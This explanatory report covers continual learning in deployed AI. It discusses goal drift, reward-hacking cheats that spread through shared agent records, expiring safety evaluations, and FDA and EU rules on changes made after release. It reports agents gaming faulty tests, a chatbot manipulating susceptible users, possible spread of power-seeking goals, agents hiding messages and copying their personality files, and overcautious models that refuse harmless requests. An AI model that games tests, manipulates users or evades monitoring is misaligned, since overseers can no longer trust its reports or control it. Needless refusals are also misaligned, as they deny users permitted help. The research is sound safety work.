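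### Three ways an agent's goals could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that an agent that keeps learning after release could acquire different goals from the ones its developer tested. It describes three ways this could happen, which could reinforce one another.

First, the developer doesn't choose the data that a deployed agent learns from. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job is trained to do whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

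There is good evidence that ordinary use can reward bad behaviour. Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid difficult edits, and a chatbot trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the most susceptible ones. It's less certain that learning bad behaviour in one task would make an agent behave badly in others. Research on emergent misalignment shows that it can, but the insecure-code experiments used thousands of bad examples and no good ones, whereas most jobs would supply both. The control experiments also suggest that context matters, so an agent that learns to deceive its customers may be more likely to misbehave elsewhere than one that learns to write insecure code for a security course.

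The second route is reflection that reorganises the agent's values. A person can start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to see them all as special cases of one principle, such as maximising welfare. The essay, following the AI researcher Richard Ngo, calls this value systematisation. Suppose an assistant trained to be both kind and honest keeps meeting customers who would be happier with a lie. It has to resolve the conflict again in every conversation unless it has a memory, in which case it could record the rule that kindness comes first and apply it everywhere.

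Memory features already exist, so such conclusions could plausibly last. It is more doubtful that agents will question their basic goals and not just their plans. The essay argues that choosing a plan sometimes means asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and that this habit could extend to larger goals. Developers may also encourage such questioning. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection. But the essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger value systematisation, and it cites no experiment in which reflection changed a deployed agent's values. Some changes might be improvements, such as greater concern for animals.

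The third route is the spread of harmful values between copies of a model, through shared memory or shared weight updates. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why these values might have an advantage. A copy whose goal is long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to other copies, while a copy whose only goal is to finish its current task doesn't. The goal of long-term influence could therefore become common even if it is rare at first. Redwood Research describes the risk as speculative and says there are no clear examples yet.

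A commenter on the Alignment Forum page for *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that memories stored as text should face weaker selection in use than a model's behaviour faces during reinforcement learning, and that if training hasn't produced a desire for power, later use is very unlikely to. This argument is less reassuring if the developer worked hard to prevent such goals in training and then did nothing after release.

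Misalignment can spread through training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Copies of a model that learn from one another's outputs might pass on misalignment in the same way.

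### Cheating that spreads among agents

The largest study of spread between agents looked at the spread of cheating rather than goals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to get around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

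Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, even though the records there had no labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

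These results show that bad behaviour can spread quickly through a shared record, but not that the agents' values changed, because their weights stayed fixed throughout and the record also contained a way to pass an otherwise impossible test.

The results on new problems are more relevant to continual learning. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record the first time. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

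The effect also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter long-term memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

### Mixing safety examples into each update

Replay is the best-tested protection. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They used the safety examples both to train the model on the written replies and to keep its outputs close to those of the original model. The table shows the results after three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmless requests are again ones that sound dangerous.

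| Training | Mistral: complied with harmful requests | Mistral: refused harmless requests | Llama: complied with harmful requests | Llama: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and written replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
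| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on written replies made Mistral much safer than it was originally, but it then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original outputs mostly preserved each model's behaviour, including its faults, so it is a good choice if the original model was already safe, as in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.

In two of the orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests as examples lowered Mistral's refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points, though its compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. The models' scores on the three tasks barely changed with any of the methods, so a company that tested only those tasks would miss both the loss of safety and the excess refusals.

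Safety examples did less well on Guo and colleagues' broader measure, possibly because examples of refusals do little to preserve truthfulness. Making them 10% of the training data raised the final score from 43.6 to 64.8, still far below the original 91.4. Guo and colleagues' method reached 85.2. It uses gradient projection to keep updates away from the directions that matter most for safety, and penalises changes in the model's outputs on safety examples. It also tests the model after each subject and retrains it on safety examples if its refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%. The model still learned the new subjects almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

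### Updates that people can limit or read

According to the essay on continual learning, all three routes are much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and illegible. An update is bounded if it can't move the system arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and legible if people can read what has changed.

Limiting how much further training changes a model may not preserve its safety training if the limit applies to the wrong property. For example, a developer might try to keep the model's refusal direction fixed, because earlier research found that refusals depend heavily on this single direction in a model's internal representations. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, matching the original outputs kept Mistral's refusal direction nearly unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on written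 replies lowered the similarity to 0.718 but reduced harmful compliance to 1.0%.

The simplest legible update is a note in a text file, which people can inspect and delete. This makes problems easier to find, but finding them doesn't always stop them from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would help. Redwood Research proposes clearing memories periodically and giving groups of agents separate memories, but it hasn't tested either measure.

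Text has other weaknesses. Redwood Research warns that agents could hide messages in it, and the essay notes that an agent could easily copy the files that define its personality and use them to start new agents. Text may also limit what a system can learn. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing new fields of knowledge would require changes to the weights. If that's right, developers will have a strong incentive to use weight updates, which are harder to read than text, for their most ambitious research.

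### Repeated character training and later corrections

Character training teaches a model stable values and ways of behaving. The essay suggests repeating a small amount of it during use, perhaps every day before the updated model is redeployed. This is only a proposal, and the closest experiment gives a reason for caution. Rao and colleagues trained their Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again.

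Updating a model after release can also make it safer. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that developers may discover new kinds of failure, and that laws and social norms change, so a model that behaved acceptably at release may later need correction. The drop in Mistral's harmful compliance from 52.1% to 1.0% shows that an update can fix a fault that was there from the start, although the extra refusals show that it can also introduce a new one. The essay expresses the hope that continual learning will let developers correct mistakes quickly, and more reliably than by rewriting the model's standing instructions. But it also cautions that a method good at teaching new skills may not be equally good at teaching better behaviour.

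## What does a safety test still show once the model has changed?

A safety test result applies to the version of the model that the developer tested. After an update, that result is only as reliable as the evidence that the update didn't change the tested behaviour. For large language models that evidence is usually weak, so the developer has to test again, which is expensive when updates are frequent.

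### Why test results expire

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Users get the model that the developer tested, so the results hold until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that if the weights keep changing during use, the results describe a model that is no longer in service.

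The article's example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when tested. Some users object to its refusals, many of them with good reason, such as authorised security work. If the assistant learns from users' satisfaction, it will refuse less and less often, even though nobody attacks it and no engineer chooses the change.

This loss of validity can be sudden, although the article compares it to a half-life, which implies gradual decline. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated programs that plan a car's path on seven groups of driving records in turn and tested them in simulated traffic. One planner's driving score started at 0.82 out of 1, averaged about 0.79 over the first six updates, and fell to 0.32 after the seventh, which used records labelled "stationary". A test after the sixth update would have given no warning of the drop. When the researchers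 moved the "stationary" records to fourth place, the score collapsed after the fourth update instead.

According to the article, the leading models don't yet learn continually at scale. Cursor's coding agent comes fairly close, with a new version about every five hours. Cursor can test each version before release, but each result stays current for only about five hours.

### When an old result carries over

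Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability applies to a stated version, use and definition of failure. The simplest estimate of a failure rate also needs test inputs that match real use, independent trials, a fixed configuration and a judge that recognises every failure. An update changes the configuration, so the developer needs separate evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

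That evidence has to be very strong. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied replacements for safety software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. If the old version's failure rate is p, and c is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected failure rate could be as high as

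1 − (1 − p) · c

Suppose the old version failed in 0.1% of cases. If we are 99% confident that an update did no harm, the upper limit on the new version's chance of failure is 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. After ten such updates, our confidence that none did harm could be as low as 90%, and the limit rises to about 10%. These limits are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that a worse version fails every time. Even a short test could rule that out, but the old record alone doesn't justify a lower limit.

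A mathematical proof would be better evidence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating a region of weights in which a tested property is certain to hold. If an update would take the weights outside that region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The developer can then use any training method and any new data without repeating the original test.

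The two-weight model, which starts at (1, 1), shows how a safe region can limit learning. If the developer accepts any answer between 1.9 and 2.1 on task A, where the answer is the sum of the weights, a safe region is the box in which each weight lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The ideal solution for both tasks, (0, 2), lies far outside this box. The method would move the weights back to (0.95, 1.05), where the answer on task B is 0.95 instead of 0, so the model would have learned almost nothing. A slanted region could include (0, 2), but boxes are easier to calculate with.

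In deep networks, the calculated limits become looser, and the early layers may end up almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues got useful guarantees on small tasks, and in their experiment with photographs they updated only a network's last layer. The guarantee also covers only data like the test examples, so a certificate for lottery scams would not cover rental scams.

### Averages that hide broken cases

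Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, and an update raises this to 920. The update could have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 50 and broken 30. Researchers call the 30 broken cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all 1,000 cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 3%. Other researchers divide by the 900 cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.3%.

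The average also doesn't show which cases the update broke. If the 30 were requests for help with a weapon, which the model used to refuse, the developer should stop the release even if the update corrected 50 arithmetic mistakes.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

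| Update | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: right answers lost | School maths: accuracy | School maths: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

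The losses on general knowledge probably overstate the damage. The old models answered those multiple-choice questions without written reasoning and got only 28% to 42% right, so some of the correct answers that were lost were presumably lucky guesses.

Chance also affects the results of the driving experiments. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 test scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of flips with the number that a change of seed alone would produce.

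Their results also show why an updated model should be compared with the version in service. Backward transfer compares a model's later score on each task with its score just after it learned that task. By that measure, 12 updated copies of one planner lost 116 passes and gained 117, so forgetting looked close to zero. Compared with the planner in service before the updates, they lost 146 passes and gained 56.

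Developers have several ways to reduce negative flips. *FlipGuard* (2024) lists earlier methods, including distillation from the old model and mixing the predictions of the old and new models. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter to keep the new model compatible with the old one. The adapter reduced negative flips while preserving most of the accuracy gain, and it helped most when the two versions were about equally good.

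A developer could also keep the old model running and send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. This requires predicting the flips, and Sheng and Lu found no signal that worked for every task. On general knowledge, the new model's confidence predicted flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and across all questions the AUROC fell to about 0.6. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three trials, accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had right.

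### What retesting costs

Rare failures take many trials to rule out. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

A model with no failures in 3,000 trials has a failure rate below about 0.1%. To repeat this test on five updates a day, a developer would need 15,000 trials a day for each property it checks, such as refusing to write malware. If a specialist took five minutes to judge each reply, at $111 an hour, the reviews would cost about $139,000 a day.

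Automatic judges are much cheaper, but they make mistakes. If the judge misses half of all failures, the same clean result shows only that the failure rate is below 0.2%. Similar prompts also weaken the result. If the 3,000 trials are ten rewordings each of 300 requests, and the model treats every rewording of a request alike, they provide no more evidence than 300 trials, and the limit rises to 1%.

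The developer can run the same 3,000 prompts on every version, so it doesn't need 15,000 new ones a day. But if it keeps choosing updates that score well on those prompts, it gradually fits the model to the test. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that warns engineers when they have used a test set too often. The paper considers 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests reasonable, since two to four engineers could supply them in a day at two seconds per label. At five minutes per label, even 30,000 would take 2,500 hours. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, adds that a model that keeps learning may adapt to the tests, especially if the results feed back into its training.

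Strict tests also block good updates. A version with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) notes that a test that rejects every update admits no harmful ones but also prevents the system from learning. It recommends counting the useful updates a test blocks, the harmful ones it admits, and the full cost of the evidence.

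These figures are for one shared model. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that learned separately and changed five times a day, the same standard would require 150 million trials a day for each property.

### Testing histories as well as versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing how a system changes with experience. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated histories in a sandbox:

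1. The evaluators choose the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's replies, or let the system choose its own next task. Some of the histories imitate attackers.
2. The system learns from each history in the same way as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning and run ordinary tests of what the system can do and what it tends to do.

The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to them. They would also be used to train a monitor. After release, the monitor would forecast from the system's current state and likely next inputs whether, for example, the system's rate of harmful replies will soon pass a limit. The developer could then step in before the behaviour appeared.

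The paper proposes this method but reports no experiments. If evaluators simulated 300 histories and stopped each one ten times for a 3,000-trial test, they would need to run 9 million trials. If none of the histories ended badly, the true share of bad histories would probably be below 1%. But 1% of a million users is still 10,000 people, and the estimate holds only if the simulated users behave like real ones.

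Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two obstacles that more computing power might not overcome. A learning system could be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its experience quickly grow into large differences in behaviour. Forecasts would then fail beyond a certain point, as weather forecasts do. The system could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which it reaches only after rare sequences of inputs. Attackers could search for these sequences. A single simulated history can reveal the second problem and a pair can reveal chaos, but no number of good histories can prove that either problem is absent.

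They don't know how common these problems are in real systems, and they want evaluators to find out, starting with today's chatbots that have memories. They also suggest designing systems whose behaviour is easier to forecast. A developer could choose learning rules that make similar histories lead to similar behaviour, or stop the learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

### How well drift measures work

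One way to test less often is to measure how far a model has moved and retest only when it has moved a long way. In June 2026, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros tested this idea in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, using three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They trained one adapter per model on three tasks in a row, with 500 examples per task: classifying statements by central banks, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task, they measured the KL divergence between the updated and original models' next-token predictions on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows this drift, with the average accuracy on all three tasks in brackets.

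| Model | Original | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 (40%) | 3.0 (52%) | 3.7 (44%) | 8.0 (32%) |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0 (38%) | 0.5 (52%) | 0.4 (61%) | 3.3 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 (43%) | 0.5 (54%) | 0.7 (58%) | 3.8 (49%) |

Gemma drifted furthest and ended up worst, which gives the measure some support. But a drift limit of 3 would have stopped Gemma after the first task, when it had improved by 12 points, and Qwen after the last, when it was 21 points better than the original. The correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.85 with the tasks in this order but only −0.29 with the order reversed, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

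Some of the drift may come from a change in format. The researchers trained the models to reply with only a letter or a number, which changes the first token of a reply even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Paula and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for describing change but not yet for setting limits. They didn't test safety, and a model could presumably stop refusing harmful requests while its drift on ordinary prompts stayed small.

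### Limits, logs and frozen parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four safeguards for systems that learn during use, and says none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, with automatic retesting when a system exceeds it. Developers can already measure drift, but nobody has shown how much drift invalidates an earlier safety result.

Detailed logs of what a system has learned are more practical. Meta already keeps a copy of each nightly version of its hardware predictor. A log of the training data can help engineers trace a fault after someone notices it, but it is less useful for predicting faults, because batches that look harmless separately can create a backdoor when a model trains on them together.

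Another suggestion is to keep the parts of a system that make it safe separate from the parts that learn. Adapters on a frozen model already do this in a crude way, and removing the adapter restores the tested version exactly. But while the adapter is active, it can change any of the model's answers. In the driving experiments, the "stationary" update harmed performance on other kinds of scenario about twice as much when the researchers trained only an adapter as when they trained all the weights. Replay prevented nearly all of this damage when that update came last.

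Placing a frozen safety filter outside the model separates the two more cleanly, because the model's learning can't alter the filter. Chan suggests classifiers that check a system while it runs, including some that need little compute and read the model's internal activity, but notes that researchers haven't yet tried them with continual learning. A classifier that reads internal activity could go out of date as the model changes, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that fixed filters may miss new kinds of harmful behaviour.

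The Initiative's most ambitious idea is to check whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour are still intact. Such checks could take little enough computation to run after every update, and might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. But researchers don't have mature methods for following a mechanism through training, and simple versions can mislead. For example, an alarm based on Mistral's refusal direction would have flagged the training that made the model much safer. Sheng and Lu also found that changes in a model's internal representations predicted which school maths answers an update would break little better than chance.

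Chan also proposes metamorphic tests, which check that two related inputs get the same answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. The test remains usable when the laws change, because it doesn't depend on what they are. A similar test for the scam filter could check that changing an advert's colour never changes the verdict. This would still work after the company rewrote its policy, but a filter that approved every advert would also pass.

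## What do laws require when an AI system changes after release?

Laws that require an assessment before release usually let a developer make some later changes without a new assessment. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can get approval for planned changes in advance, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. Rules for general-purpose language models mostly require developers to document or disclose a change rather than wait for permission.

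An approval covers the version that the assessor examined, so the law has to specify which later changes require a new approval. If every change did, a company could hardly update a model each week, but without any such requirement, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then sell a different one.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The exception is binding law. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) adds non-binding advice on how to write a plan, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has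 three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including whether it will reach every device or only certain hospitals or patients
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the results the new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will release it and inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

If the plan includes a change and the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can release the new version without another application, but it must still document the change in its own records. A plan can cover changes such as retraining on new data or supporting another make of scanner, but it can't change what the device is for. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

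The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves without human review, and it suggests setting clear limits on such updates. In practice, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*.

### One change inside a plan and one outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects almost as many unstable patients as the original did. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original detected 90% and the plan allowed a drop of at most 2 percentage points, the retrained model would have to detect at least 88%.

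The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly, and the results show with enough confidence that the detection rate is still above 88%. The plan covers this change, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases the new version.

Suppose the retrained model has the same detection and false alarm rates as before, but the engineers notice that it can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs to submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The new version may well be better, but nobody has reviewed the evidence for the new claim.

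A change listed in the plan still needs a new application if the manufacturer tests it differently from how the plan describes. In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application.

The alarm plan compares each new version with the original device, not with the previous version. This prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were allowed to lower the share of patients detected by 2 percentage points from the previous version, five updates could lower it from 90% to 80%.

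### How manufacturers use the plans

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors use CT scans to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188.

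These gains could easily be due to chance, but the plan required evidence that neither rate had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points, not that either had improved. That margin is generous for a device that originally detected only 41% of cases. In a large enough test, a version that detected 32% could pass and also meet the separate minimum of 30%.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Use may be growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

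The public summaries of those radiology plans didn't mention continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. This is a serious gap, because Kopanitsa found that even an unchanged device can become less accurate. A plan allows a manufacturer to fix such a decline but doesn't ensure that anyone notices it. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual decline, because manufacturers don't have to report it.

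### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's main rules on modification concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or act as safety components in medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The scam filter probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because filtering adverts isn't one of the listed uses.

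Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the same article, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

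*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that record must be. A provider could commit to retraining the system monthly on new job applications and keeping error rates for men and women within stated limits, which an assessor could check. A statement that the system will improve with use would presumably be too vague.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives some harder cases. A retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, with performance reviews and video analysis as new inputs, that is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether routine retraining on the past year's applications counts, since it could change how the system treats different groups. Lowering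 the score needed for the shortlist might also count, even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

Judging each system separately can miss some risks. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to set off ward alarms at thresholds that depend on those estimates. A planned update to the first system may make the estimates more accurate but the alarms less reliable. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system.

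Article 15(4) of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The lender that stopped lending to freelancers was caught in such a loop. The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy, so a lender could choose to approve some applicants at random.

Most of these rules don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

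| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | Law, applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Law, applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Law, in application since 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission's guidelines on substantial modification | Still in preparation in June 2026 |
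| Change plans in the EU's separate law on medical devices | Proposal |

The amendment doesn't list Article 43 among the provisions it postpones, but the article has little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Tying the rules to design changes gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when it needs an update.

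The proposed change plans for medical devices would resemble the American ones. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the proposed plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative systems.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to compare an update with. The AI Act instead requires the model's provider to keep technical documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce systemic risks. If another company fine-tunes the model and becomes a provider itself, its duties cover only the modification. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes a provider when its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

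A company can take on heavier duties without training the model. CERRE gives the example of a firm that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, that firm will be the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase but requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely set the threshold themselves. The law requires only disclosure, so developers don't need state approval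 for the update.

In December 2026, Congress was considering several proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Any federal rule that required approval before release would have to specify whether an update counts as a release. Developers' own promises are weaker still. For example, OpenAI's commitment to test for sycophancy, made after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, was voluntary.

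### Will these rules miss systems that learn in use?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that rules designed for identifiable models with fixed abilities will work badly once models learn from their users. Audits done before release will go out of date, and the amount of computation used in the original training will become a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

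Computation is a weak measure of how much a model has changed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 200 billion parameters that took 10²⁵ operations to train, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, around a millionth of the Commission's one-third threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Small models can also gain abilities with little computation. An opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, cites an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% by training on notes it had written.

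The opposing view is that regulators can review updates in proportion to their risk. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* analysed 143 updates that five leading developers released between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, for example by adding abilities or extending a model to new platforms, while only 4.8% focused on safety. It recommends full risk assessments for updates that add abilities or features, and simpler checks or none for minor improvements.

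That seems manageable for ordinary releases. About 87 of the 143 updates would have needed a closer look, or roughly one per company per month. Existing law can also limit the work. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

Proportionate review is much harder for a system like Cursor's coding agent, whose five-hour cycle could produce more than 140 versions a month. It is harder still when each customer's copy learns separately, because reviewers have to know what has changed in each copy before deciding how closely to examine it. A plan agreed in advance could limit how far each copy's behaviour may change, and the FDA's guidance already allows for devices that adapt to one hospital or patient. But these limits depend on reliable measures of drift, which developers don't yet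 have for large language models.

### Who is liable for what a system learns?

Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that trains a model not to discriminate. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have detected it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model, and the software company is somewhere in between. Wilf-Townsend doesn't say which of the three should be responsible, though he sees a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to break the law.

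The *Mint* column proposes holding the agent's firm strictly liable, meaning liable no matter how careful it was. It compares developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter, but developers would first have to build safeguards that survive further learning.

The comparison with an electricity company is weak because the company doesn't design its customers' appliances, whereas an AI developer decides how its model learns. The developer is also usually better able than the customer to prevent further learning from weakening the model's safety training. Strict liability would make customers more careful, but it wouldn't give them the means to find the fault.

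*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* suggests that, under proportionate review, a company whose fine-tuning creates new risks should take over part of the responsibility for managing them. The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems by making a company that substantially modifies one its provider. This rule determines who must comply with the Act and who can be fined, but not who must compensate a victim.

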